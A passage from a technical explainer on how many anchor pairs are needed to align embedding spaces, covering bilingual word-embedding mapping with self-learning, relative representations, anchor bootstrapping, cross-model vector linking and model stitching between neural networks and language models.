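With 5,000 pairs, self-learning hardly changed the Italian result and slightly worsened the German and Finnish ones. With 25 pairs, direct fitting translated only one of the 1,500 Italian test words correctly, since 25 anchors leave most of the map's parameters undetermined. Self-learning started from the same kind of map but ended within about 2.5 points of the result from 5,000 pairs.

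A dictionary with almost no correct entries can still lead to a better one, plausibly because many of the wrong entries are useful. If the first map pairs "dog" with the Italian word for "cat", this pair moves the next map in roughly the right direction, because the words for the two animals lie close together in both spaces. Pairs of unrelated words move the map in many different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. With 200,000 pairs, even a slight tendency towards the right region can produce a better second map.

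The accuracy figures also understate how good the final maps were. When Artetxe and colleagues checked a sample of the errors by hand, about a third were acceptable translations. Some were other forms of the right word, and others were missing from the test dictionary, such as "salita" for "climb". Nearly a third of the real errors involved names, which the maps often translated as similar names, such as "BMW" for "Volvo" and "Jason" for "Ryan".

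A second test compared the similarity of English and Italian words in the aligned space with human ratings. The correlation was 0.626 with 25 seed pairs and 0.624 with 5,000. A method trained on nearly two million translated sentences reached only 0.331, probably because it could not use the much larger collections of untranslated text.

### Why the seed hardly affects the final map

The small effect of the seed makes sense once we know what the algorithm maximises. Let xᵢ be the vectors of the source words and zⱼ those of the target words. Artetxe and colleagues argued that self-learning implicitly searches for the orthogonal map W with the largest value of

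Σᵢ maxⱼ (Wxᵢ) · zⱼ.

To compute this value, we map each source word, find the target word most similar to it, and add up the similarities. Neither step of a round can lower the total, because step 2 keeps the pairs fixed and finds the map that maximizes their total similarity, while step 3 keeps the map fixed and pairs each word with the most similar target word. The algorithm therefore settles on a local maximum, a map that neither step can improve, though a very different map may have a higher total.

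The formula doesn't include the seed dictionary, so the shapes of the two sets of word vectors distinguish good maps from bad ones. A bad map sends most words to places with no target word nearby, so its total is low. The 200,000 words provide a lot of information about a map with 44,850 free parameters.

The seed dictionary only determines where the search starts. All the starting maps that lead to the same local maximum form that maximum's basin of attraction. The seed has to put the first map in the right basin, and the unpaired words determine where the search goes from there.

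The experiments support the view that the seeds do not determine the final map. Five different seed dictionaries of 25 English-Italian pairs gave an average accuracy of 38.15 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.75. If the seeds had determined the map, each set would have fixed a different small part of it, and the results would have varied widely. Runs seeded with the 5,000 pairs also gave the same translation as runs seeded with the numerals for 76 percent of the test words.

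A random start, however, gave 0 percent accuracy. The search got stuck in a poor local maximum, although it used the same unpaired words as the successful runs. Those words contained enough information to recognise a good map, but the algorithm could not find one from an arbitrary starting point. The total similarity also stayed lower than in the successful runs, so one can detect this kind of failure without a test dictionary.

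The seed still has some influence within the basin. The runs from 25 pairs and from 5,000 pairs disagreed on 40 percent of the test words. In most of these cases both translations were wrong, and only about 9 percent of the test words were translated correctly by one run but not the other. The two runs probably ended at different but nearby maxima.

### Numerals as free anchors

The shared numerals are strings of digits, such as 7 or 1992, that occur in both vocabularies. A program can pair each one with itself. There were 2,772 such pairs for Italian, 2,148 for German and 2,345 for Finnish. The numeral results therefore show that anchors can be obtained without human translation, but not that a small number is enough.

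The numeral results also show that the number of anchors can be misleading. Each list held at least seven times as many pairs as the spaces had dimensions, yet fitting the map directly from numerals gave less than 1 percent accuracy in all three languages. This is probably because numerals resemble one another and vary along only a few directions of the space, so thousands of them can leave the map badly determined in other directions. The numerals were still good enough to start self-learning.

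*Beyond Offline Mapping* (Ormazabal et al., 2020) reports a case where numerals failed even with self-learning. Its method keeps the English embeddings fixed and trains the other language's embeddings from scratch, using known translations as reference points. This worked with lists of about 1,100 to 2,400 numeral pairs for German, Spanish, French, Finnish and Russian. The Chinese list had only 244 pairs, and accuracy from English to Chinese was 4.9 percent. About 3,300 identically spelled words raised it to 38.9 percent.

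Far fewer than 244 anchors can be enough, as 25 ordinary translations were for Italian. Chinese is more distant from English than Italian is, the Chinese training text was much smaller, and the method was different. The type of anchor probably matters too. Averaged over all six languages and both directions, accuracy from numerals was 2.6 percent without self-learning and 53.9 percent with it. Identically spelled words gave 53.9 percent without self-learning, so they determined much more of the alignment by themselves.

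### Starting without any pairs

If the seed only has to choose the right basin, another source of information might replace it. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, in which two models compete. A discriminator learns to tell mapped source words from real target words, while the alignment map learns to make them indistinguishable. This training needs no word pairs because it compares the two sets of word vectors as wholes.

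Starting from the adversarial map, the team took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as anchors and computed a Procrustes fit. With Wikipedia embeddings and a correction for hubs, this method translated 81.7 percent of the English test words correctly into Spanish, while a Procrustes fit from a 5,000-word dictionary reached 81.4 percent. The dictionary was more useful for distant languages. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with it and 44.0 percent without it for Russian, and 42.7 percent with it and 32.5 percent without it for Chinese.

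The training text made an even larger difference. From English to Italian, accuracy without seed pairs was 66.2 percent with Wikipedia embeddings but 45.1 percent with the embeddings Artetxe and colleagues had used. Conneau and colleagues attribute this mainly to the text, since words probably occur together in similar ways across Wikipedia's language editions. Numerals could not have replaced the adversarial start on their Wikipedia data, because the training text contained no digits.

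Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, found a starting point without adversarial training. For each word, they computed its similarity to every frequent word in its own language and sorted these numbers by size. They could then compare the lists across languages without knowing which words the numbers belonged to. The list for "two" looks more like the list for its Italian translation, "due", than like the list for "cane" (dog).

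Matching words by these lists gave an English-Italian dictionary that was 0.52 percent correct. The original self-learning algorithm could not improve on this dictionary, although it had succeeded when started from 25 word pairs, whose first map translated only 0.07 percent of the test words correctly. The accuracy of the first map is therefore a poor predictor of whether the search will succeed.

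To make the search more robust, the team used only the 20,000 most frequent words, guessed translations in both directions and corrected for hubs with CSLS. At first, they also ignored a random 90 percent of the possible pairs in each round, which helps the search leave a poor local maximum. The new method averaged 48.13 percent accuracy for English-Italian, compared with the 39.67 percent the 2017 algorithm reached with 5,000 pairs. The gain came from the better procedure, so it does not mean that the 5,000 pairs did harm.

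The method succeeded in all ten runs for each of Italian, German, Finnish and Spanish. The program by Conneau and colleagues, with its default settings, succeeded in three runs for Italian, nine for German, none for Finnish and six for Spanish. Without the correction for hubs, the new method's accuracy fell to zero in all four languages, as it did when the search started from a random map.

### Failures without pairs and the use of identical words

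Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the adversarial method on languages that differ more from English. They compared it with a simple method that paired all words spelled the same in both languages and then ran the same Procrustes refinement. The table shows the percentage of words translated correctly.

| Languages | No pairs | Identically spelled words |
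|---|---|---|
| English-Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English-Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| English-Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English-Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English-Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English-Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| English-Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| Estonian-Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |

Accuracy for Finnish was still zero with a larger collection of 1.7 billion words. But about one run in ten succeeded for Estonian, Finnish and Greek, with roughly the same accuracy as the Turkish result. A good map therefore existed for these languages too, but the search usually failed to find it, a problem that anchors can fix.

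Alignment without pairs also failed when the two spaces came from different kinds of text or different training methods. English and Spanish aligned well when both embeddings came from parliamentary debates, or both from medical documents. When one came from debates and the other from medical documents, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy also fell from 81.89 percent to zero when the Spanish embeddings were trained with a different algorithm from the English ones. Using identically spelled words as seed pairs gave decent results for many of the text combinations where the adversarial method failed.

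To predict such failures, Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting graphs for the two languages. The more similar the graphs were, the better alignment without translation pairs worked, with a correlation of about 0.89 across the eight language pairs in the table.

Identically spelled words are as easy to collect as numerals and usually far more numerous. Using vocabularies of 200,000 words, Ormazabal and colleagues found that English shared about 57,600 words with Spanish and 37,700 with Finnish. It shared 4,300 with Russian and 3,300 with Chinese, even though both use other scripts. Some of these anchors are wrong, because words with the same spelling can have different meanings. The alignments still succeeded, so the method tolerates some such errors, but these results don't establish how few correct pairs would have been enough.

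### Seed sizes across 210 language combinations

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* They translated words from each of 15 varied languages, including Basque, Korean, Thai and Turkish, into the other 14, for a total of 210 combinations. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all test words. A word scores 1 if its correct translation ranks first among the candidates, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

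The robust 2018 method of Artetxe and colleagues, which aligns languages without known word pairs, failed in 87 of the 210 language combinations, scoring at most 0.01 in all five attempts. It failed in every combination with Korean or Thai as the source language and in ten of the fourteen with Basque. No combination failed when self-learning started from 500 or 1,000 known pairs. The best version of this approach, which kept only pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours, beat alignment without known pairs in all 210 combinations.

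Earlier studies suggested that methods without word pairs were as good as those with a seed dictionary. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to an unfair comparison, in which only the methods without pairs used self-learning and careful preparation of the embeddings. Under equal conditions, a few hundred pairs gave better results, even for similar languages, where alignment without pairs works well.

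The averages for translation from Finnish into the other 14 languages show how self-learning changes the value of a dictionary:

| Known pairs | Direct fitting | Self-learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | not possible | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.324 | 0.348 |

Self-learning from 1,000 word pairs performed about as well as direct fitting from 5,000. Direct fitting from 1,000 pairs performed worse than self-learning from no pairs, although self-learning without pairs failed completely on four of the fourteen combinations.

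Known pairs prevented complete failure on distant languages, but scores stayed low. From Basque to Turkish, the score was zero without pairs, 0.189 with 500 and 0.212 with 1,000. From Turkish to Thai, it was zero, 0.109 and 0.137. The word vectors of the languages in each pair are arranged too differently for any single orthogonal map to fit well, however many anchors are used. These results do not show whether 25 pairs would have been enough for such languages, and the 25-pair experiments of 2017 covered only Italian, German and Finnish, each paired with English.

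### Where self-learning stops helping

Self-learning helps less as the dictionary grows. Sachidananda, Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Filtered Inner Product Projection for Crosslingual Embedding Alignment*, compared alignment methods on all 28 language pairs from a set of eight languages, using essentially the same ranking score. With 1,000 known word pairs, the Procrustes fit averaged 0.299 without self-learning and 0.379 with it. With 5,000 word pairs, it averaged 0.405 without self-learning, while a self-learning version scored 0.398.

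This suggests that self-learning helps at 1,000 pairs but not at 5,000. The comparison at 5,000 is not quite fair, though, because the self-learning version started from only 3,000 of the pairs. In the larger study by Vulić and colleagues, the best self-learning method still improved on direct fitting with 5,000 pairs in 164 of 210 combinations, although the average rose only slightly, from 0.286 to 0.302. With 500 or 1,000 pairs, self-learning improved all 210.

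Sachidananda and colleagues also developed a method called FIPP. It compares the similarity of every two dictionary words in one language with the similarity of their translations in the other, and uses only the cases where the two similarities roughly agree. FIPP scored 0.344 with 1,000 pairs, 0.406 with 1,000 pairs and self-learning, and 0.442 with 5,000 pairs and no self-learning. So even with this better method, the pairs guessed by self-learning did not fully replace 4,000 known ones.

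This is probably because guessed pairs add errors as well as information. Even unreliable guesses help when the dictionary has only 25 pairs, but 5,000 pairs already provide more than 16 per dimension, so further guesses help mainly if they are accurate. The explanation also fits the 2017 German and Finnish results, where self-learning from 5,000 pairs did slightly worse than direct fitting.

### Word translation by language models

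In 2025 and 2026, people can get a translation by asking a language model. Because a single network learns many languages together, there are no separately trained spaces to align and no seed dictionary to measure. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes how such a network can carry a word's meaning across languages. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, copy whole words by meaning, and the information they carry can be expressed in different languages.

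Shared words can still act as anchors when one network learns two languages. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) examines models trained on Dutch and English. The researchers varied which words shared one embedding across the languages and which had separate ones. In one version, the languages shared only punctuation and names. The models generally kept the two languages apart, except at words with a shared embedding, where knowledge of one language made the word easier to process in the other.

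This happened even with false friends, words that look the same but have different meanings. A shared embedding thus connects the languages even when the connection is wrong, much like an incorrect entry in a seed dictionary. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) finds a related problem in larger multilingual models, which have trouble connecting spelling with meaning when words look alike in two languages.

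We can learn little from these models about how few anchors are enough, because their training text contains an unknown number of translated pages, bilingual word lists and sentences that mix languages. The older experiments are more informative because the researchers trained the two spaces separately and chose the number of pairs themselves.

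## Experiments on relative representations and model stitching

Researchers have also asked how many anchors it takes to align whole neural networks, because they want to feed one network's output into another. Anchors are often easy to get, since anyone who can run both networks can give them the same photographs or sentences. They are scarce when the networks take different languages as input, or when only stored embeddings are available. As in word translation, the number needed depends on the method. Experiments that rely on anchors alone have mostly used hundreds or thousands, while methods that also search the unpaired data have started from 15.

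### Coordinates made of similarities

Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to compare two embedding spaces without fitting a map. They choose n anchors a₁, …, aₙ and replace each item's vector x with its cosine similarities to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ)).

This list is the item's relative representation. The second model's list uses the same anchors in the same order, but all the vectors come from the second model. Both lists have n entries, even if the two models use vectors of different lengths.

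The lists of cosine similarities agree whenever the spaces differ only by an orthogonal map R. The cosine similarity of x and a is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. R preserves lengths, and (Rx)·(Ra) = xᵀRᵀRa = x·a, because RᵀR = I. Scaling the whole space by a constant factor doesn't change the similarities either, but shifting it does, so the method needs centred spaces.

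The earlier example in the plane shows what happens with too few anchors. "Car" lies at (−0.6, 0.8) in model A. Suppose that "boat" lies at (−0.6, −0.8) and "kitten" lies very close to "cat", at (0.9998, 0.02).

| Item | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "kitten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| boat | −0.60 | −0.96 | −0.62 |

With "cat" as the only anchor, "car" and "boat" have the same relative representation. Adding "dog" as a second anchor separates them by 0.96. Adding "kitten" instead separates them by only 0.03, so a small disagreement between the models would be enough to confuse the two items. An anchor that nearly duplicates another adds almost no information.

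In d dimensions, n linearly independent anchors capture only the part of a vector that lies in the n-dimensional subspace they span. A relative representation drops the rest, and a Procrustes fit rotates it arbitrarily, so both need d anchors to preserve the whole vector.

### One anchor per dimension

Moschella and colleagues first tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word embeddings trained on different data. They drew 300 random anchors and compared the relative representations of about 20,000 words in both sets. The mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction. It was zero with the original vectors. Both spaces have 300 dimensions, so they used as many anchors as an exact orthogonal map would need.

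The team used roughly this ratio in other experiments. They trained autoencoders with 500-dimensional embeddings several times and joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. With ordinary embeddings, the error in reconstructing handwritten digits rose from 0.66 to 97.79. With relative representations built from 500 anchors, it rose only from 1.18 to 2.83.

In the most demanding test, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews to tell good ratings from bad ones, then gave it reviews in Spanish, French and Japanese. Each language had its own model with 768-dimensional embeddings. Some runs used translated reviews as anchors, and others used 768 Wikipedia sentences that exist in all four languages. The table gives F-scores in percent, which balance missed and false labels.

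| Language of the reviews | Original embeddings | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

As anchors, Wikipedia sentences worked nearly as well as product reviews for Spanish and slightly better for Japanese, although the two kinds of text have little in common. Anchors can therefore come from outside the task, provided that both models represent them sensibly.

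These experiments don't show how few anchors would suffice. In a preliminary study with a fixed image model, classification accuracy rose steadily as the team added anchors. Results were less regular when a network learned from relative representations throughout its training. For a network that classified scientific papers by their citations, extra anchors did not always help, and some training runs collapsed.

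### Choosing and averaging anchors

If near-duplicate anchors add little, a well-spread set should work better than a random one of the same size. Moschella and colleagues compared random anchors with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from the anchors already chosen. They also tried items near cluster centres and, for words, anchors drawn only from frequent words.

For the word embeddings, the choice of anchors mattered little as long as they covered the space. Random anchors, farthest-point sampling and cluster centres all scored 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec. Choosing anchors only from the 1,000 or so most frequent words lowered the score to 0.84. Good coverage helped more between two image models, whose spaces were less similar. With 500 anchors, farthest-point sampling scored 0.37, compared with 0.27 for random anchors and 0.25 for cluster centres.

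*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) replaces single-item anchors with 300 weighted averages of many paired items, using the same weights in every model. Averaging cancels much of the difference in how the models represent individual items. If K items have equal weights and independent errors, the error of their average is smaller than a single item's by a factor of √K. Training also chooses weights that spread the anchors out and keep them nearly perpendicular.

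Their other change replaces cosine similarity with a whitened inner product,

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean of the space and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how strongly the space varies in each direction. Suppose a second space applies an invertible matrix A and a shift to every vector. The shift disappears when the mean is subtracted, and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, whose inverse cancels both copies of A. The similarity therefore survives stretching and shearing as well as rotation. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues mix 15 percent of a perfectly round covariance into Σ to keep the calculation stable, so the invariance is only approximate. Estimating μ and Σ requires no pairs.

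The gains were largest for small language models. The team embedded template-generated English sentences with GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma models and looked up each sentence in another model's space. The correct sentence ranked first in 0.3 to 9.9 percent of cases with 300 random anchors and cosine similarity, depending on the models, and in 82 to 96 percent with learned anchors and the whitened product. The two changes depend on each other. In a separate test on images, learned anchors barely helped with cosine similarity, and the whitened product often did worse than cosine similarity when the anchors were random.

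Moschella and colleagues had noticed that stitching worked worst with RexNet, an image network with 1,280 dimensions, and suspected that it needed more anchors than they had used. In the newer experiments, classifiers trained on other image networks scored only 53 to 57 percent on RexNet's features with 300 random anchors, but about 78 percent with 300 learned ones. RexNet's own classifier reached 82 percent. A list of 300 similarities was therefore long enough for this task, although much shorter than RexNet's vectors.

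However, those 300 learned anchors draw on a shared pool of paired images, and accuracy kept improving until the pool held about 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, or roughly 5 to 15 per dimension. The method uses fewer coordinates and makes better use of the available pairs, but it helps little when there are only a few dozen.

### Growing 15 seeds into 300 anchors

Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, dealt with that situation. They assumed 15 known pairs and let the unpaired data supply the other 285. Their procedure resembles self-learning on dictionaries, but it adjusts the anchors instead of a map:

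1. Choose 285 more anchors in the first space, and give each a provisional partner in the second space, starting with a random vector.
2. Compute every item's relative representation in both spaces.
3. Match the items across the spaces with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which gives every item the same total share of matches.
4. Move the provisional partners so that matched items have more similar relative representations, then return to step 2.
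5. After 250 rounds, replace each provisional partner with the nearest real item.

They repeated the FastText and Word2Vec experiment after shuffling the words to hide which vectors belonged together.

| Anchors | Rank score, FastText to Word2Vec | Rank score, Word2Vec to FastText | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 true pairs | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 300 true pairs | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
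| 15 true pairs grown to 300 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The grown set did better than 300 true pairs, probably because the procedure adjusted it to make all 20,000 words agree, whereas true pairs keep their individual irregularities. The average similarity in the last column can be misleading. With 15 pairs, the two relative representations of a word had almost the same average similarity as with 300, yet the correct word rarely ranked near the top. The representations of different words must have been nearly as similar as the two representations of the same word.

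The gains were smaller across languages. Cannistraci and colleagues moved classifiers between English and Spanish reviews, this time predicting ratings of one to five stars. With 300 anchor pairs, the F-scores in the two directions were 0.51 and 0.50. They fell to 0.44 and 0.41 with 15 pairs, and were 0.48 and 0.46 with the set grown from those 15. Growing the set recovered about half of the F-score lost by starting with 15 pairs instead of 300.

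The word test also favored the procedure because both spaces contained exactly the same words, so every item had a partner, as the matching step assumes. Real data rarely meet this assumption.

### Linking collections that only partly overlap

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*. They imagined two organisations that have embedded partly overlapping document collections with different models. The task is to find the shared documents from the vectors alone, using 15 to 30 known pairs as seeds.

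Their method relies on short distances. In the spaces of two commercial text models, the distances between nearby documents had a correlation above 0.8, but the correlation fell towards zero for documents far apart. Chen and colleagues trace this to contrastive training, which pulls together the embeddings of two versions of the same text and spreads everything else out. Near any given text, a matrix G describes how the model turns small changes of content into squared distances. In their simplified account, training minimises

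c · tr(G) − (λ/2) · log det(G).

The first term, in which tr(G) is the sum of G's diagonal entries, penalizes separating versions of the same text. The second rewards spreading out, with weight λ. The minimum is at G = (λ/2c)I, which stretches all directions equally. Two models that both reach it can differ only by a scale factor in small neighbourhoods, but this does not constrain how distant regions relate to each other. The argument assumes that the versions of a text vary equally in every direction, which is unlikely to hold exactly. The pattern was much weaker between the older word-embedding models GloVe and fastText, which are not trained this way.

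The method, called geometric embedding hashing, repeats four steps:

1. Draw many small sets of anchors from the current list, which at first contains only the seeds. Spread out the anchors within each set.
2. For each set, describe every document by its distances to the anchors, passed through a function that shrinks the influence of distant ones.
3. Propose a link when two documents are each other's nearest neighbours in this description, after a correction for hubs.
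4. Count how many sets propose each link, add the links with the most support to the list of anchors, and repeat.

The voting works because wrong links tend to depend on one particular set of anchors. In a trial with 500 sets of 30 true anchors, correct links received a median of 48 votes, and nearly all wrong links very few.

The main experiment used 15 seeds, and the two collections shared 30 percent of all documents. The table shows the percentage of shared documents that each method linked correctly. Anchor growing is the procedure of Cannistraci and colleagues.

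| Collection | Documents | Procrustes fit | Anchor growing | Geometric hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 3,633 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 95.6 |
| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 89.1 |
| ArguAna (debates) | 8,674 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 84.5 |
| SciDocs (science) | 25,657 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 81.6 |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 79.9 |

Between 77 and 83 percent of the links that geometric hashing proposed were correct. The pair of models changed from row to row, so size alone may not explain the decline down the table. On a collection of 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions, 30 seeds were enough to link 69 percent of the shared documents, or about 1.1 million, and 94 percent of the proposed links were correct.

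Anchor growing did far worse here than on words, even though Chen and colleagues gave it the number of documents the collections shared. Its matching step is designed to find a match for every document, but most documents had none. Its success with 15 seeds therefore does not carry over to collections that only partly match.

Chen and colleagues again used the seeds to start a search. When they stopped after one round on SciDocs, with 15 percent overlap, the method found 2 percent of the shared documents instead of 82. Spreading out the anchors was nearly as important. With randomly drawn sets, the method found 16 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points, which means that some runs succeeded while others failed. An appendix explains why clustered anchors are a problem. Around any document, the data vary along a limited number of directions. A set needs at least that many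 anchors to detect movement in every direction, and near-duplicate anchors make movement in some directions almost undetectable, as "kitten" did.

Extra seeds made no difference within the range tested. On SciFact, the F-score was 86 percent with 15 seeds and 85 percent with 20 or 30. The overlap between the collections mattered more, since with 15 seeds the score rose from 72 to 86 percent when the share of common documents rose from 15 to 30 percent. Fifteen seeds were evidently more than the search needed on SciFact, but Chen and colleagues did not try fewer.

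Thirty seed documents from a different dataset, run through both models, gave results in the same range as seeds from the collections themselves. This makes the method practical for private databases. However, anyone who can run both models on public text can produce thousands of anchors, so needing only fifteen seeds matters most when at least one of the models is unavailable.

### Fitting a map from the anchors

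Relative representations require the receiving network to be trained on similarities from the start. A fitted map avoids this because it produces vectors in the form the receiving network already uses. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes 2023 work by Valentino Maiorca and colleagues that translates one space directly into another. They compared affine, linear and orthogonal maps for joining image models, text models and autoencoders. With few anchors, most of such a map remains undetermined.

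In 2024, Marco Fumero and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns with latent functional maps. Their method links each item to its nearest neighbours in each space and computes the patterns that vary most smoothly over the resulting graph. The map translates k smooth patterns of one graph into k of the other, so it needs a k × k matrix instead of one whose size depends on the embedding dimensions. The patterns can be computed from unpaired data, so anchors are needed only to fit this matrix. As with principal components, this saves anchors only if the smoothest patterns of the two spaces correspond.

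### Joining the halves of two networks

A fitted map can also connect two networks at intermediate layers. In model stitching, an input passes through the early layers of network A, a small stitching layer, and then the later layers of network B. If the combined network still works, B's later layers can evidently use what A's early layers computed.

There are two ways to set the stitching layer S. Least-squares matching passes the same inputs through both networks. If uᵢ is A's activity for input i and vᵢ is B's activity at the point where the stitch enters, it minimises

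Σᵢ |S(uᵢ) − vᵢ|².

Every input is an anchor, and no labels are needed. Task training does not use vᵢ. It freezes both networks and adjusts S until the combined network gives the correct labels.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced trainable stitching layers in 2015 to swap parts of image networks. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used stitching to test whether good networks learn similar representations. The same year, Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues showed that a single affine layer could join networks of the same design from different training runs with little loss in performance.

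Matching can need few inputs because one input may yield many anchors. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), by Zizheng Pan, Jianfei Cai and Bohan Zhuang, joins image networks of different sizes and uses 100 images to initialise each stitch by least squares. The networks divide each image into 196 patches and keep a vector for each patch, so 100 images provide nearly 20,000 pairs of vectors for spaces of at most several hundred dimensions. These images provide only a starting point, because further training on the task improves the stitches. Patches from the same image also resemble each other, so 20,000 patches are less informative than 20,000 separate images.

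Text works the same way. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) connects different AI models so that they can exchange internal vectors instead of words, and fits its maps on anchor texts that each contribute several vectors. It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the least-squares error. With centred vectors as the rows of X and Y, the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse and many maps fit equally well. A positive λ selects one map and prevents extreme coefficients, but it adds no information about directions the anchors don't span.

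### Linear maps between language models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested how much of a language model's ability is preserved under an affine map. They took the last internal vector that one model computes before predicting a word, mapped it into a second model's space, and used the second model's output layer to predict the word. They did not train either model further.

Most of these maps were fitted on 4,000 example texts. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 6,000, the error on new data fell quickly up to 1,000 and then levelled off. There were many more anchors than texts, because each text gave many pairs of word-piece vectors. In one experiment, 4,000 exam questions gave about 1.55 million pairs, or around 400 for each dimension.

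On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 percent by itself and 68 percent through the output layer of Llama 3 8B. Llama scored 58 percent by itself and 48 percent through Qwen's output layer. The difference arises because the first model works out the answer and the second only turns it into a letter. With 100 questions, a score can also move by about five points by chance, and another run of the same experiment gave 70 and 58 percent.

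Writing whole answers was harder. Automatic judges gave text from the pairs of models that worked 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with about 6.5 to 7 for large models writing alone. Pairs did best when both models split text into the same tokens, but models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed even then.

Gorbett and Jana also tried to map earlier layers and found that accuracy dropped to zero. They conclude that the models become compatible only in the last one or two layers, but the evidence for this is weak. They describe sending the mapped vectors through the second model's output layer, which normally receives vectors only after they have passed through all the other layers. If the mapped vectors skipped the layers in between, the test would have failed even if the middle layers were perfectly aligned.

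Their most useful result about small numbers of anchors comes from embedding models. They trained classifiers on embeddings from Google's Gemini model, then tested them on OpenAI embeddings converted by an affine map. They first fitted the map only on general text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and then added 64 or 128 texts from the task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | General text only | With 64 task texts | With 128 task texts | Gemini's own embeddings |
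|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 85.9 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 53.5 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 99.1 |
| Question types (TREC) | 57.6 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.4 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 44.5 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 65.0 |

Gorbett and Jana take the results with general text as evidence that the map is largely independent of the task. The results on news topics fit this view, but adding the first 64 task texts gained 36 points on DBpedia and 20 on TREC. General text apparently left the map inaccurate in directions that these tasks use. A few anchors from the task's own texts corrected much of this error, because separating 14 encyclopedia topics takes at most 13 directions.

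*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) used far fewer anchors, fitting a least-squares map between each pair of five language models from 128 short inputs. It then tested whether each of 32 new inputs, once mapped, landed nearest to its counterpart. Accuracy ranged from 70 to 97 percent, compared with 3 percent for guessing. The largest maps had about four million free parameters, so 128 anchors could not have determined them.

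However, a map could pass this test even if the anchors did not fully determine it. If one space were an exact rotation of the other, with items spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the 128 anchors would span one sixteenth of those dimensions. The standard least-squares solution would send everything outside that span to zero, so a mapped item would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to its true partner. But its similarity to each of the 31 wrong candidates would typically be about 0.02, so the true partner would still easily rank first. A map that loses everything outside the anchors' span can therefore pick the right candidate out of 32, but it could fail among a million candidates or inside a working network.

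### Stitches that work without shared meaning

A stitch trained on the task can reach good accuracy even when the two networks represent different things, because the labels can create the correspondence. Suppose network A sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters, and network B recognises ten digits. In a space of at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send the ten cluster centres to any ten points, unless the centres happen to lie in an affine subspace of fewer than nine dimensions. Task training can therefore send each cluster to the region that B classifies as the desired digit, whatever the clusters represent.

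Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025). They successfully stitched together image classifiers that relied on very different features of their inputs. They also stitched networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers, and replaced the first network with clustered random noise. Noise has no meaning to share, so the accuracy of a task-trained stitch is not by itself evidence of shared meaning.

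Least-squares matching is less open to this objection, because the map has to reproduce B's activity for each input and is fitted without labels. It still needs a test on new inputs, since a map with more dimensions than anchors can reproduce the anchors perfectly whatever they mean. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) uses only affine maps, because a flexible non-linear map could bend each region separately and force a match.

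Matching can achieve a small squared error and still be wrong in a direction that varies little but that B's later layers depend on. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) therefore adds a functional test for separately trained language models. It inserts aligned states from one model into another and checks whether they drive the receiving model's behaviour.

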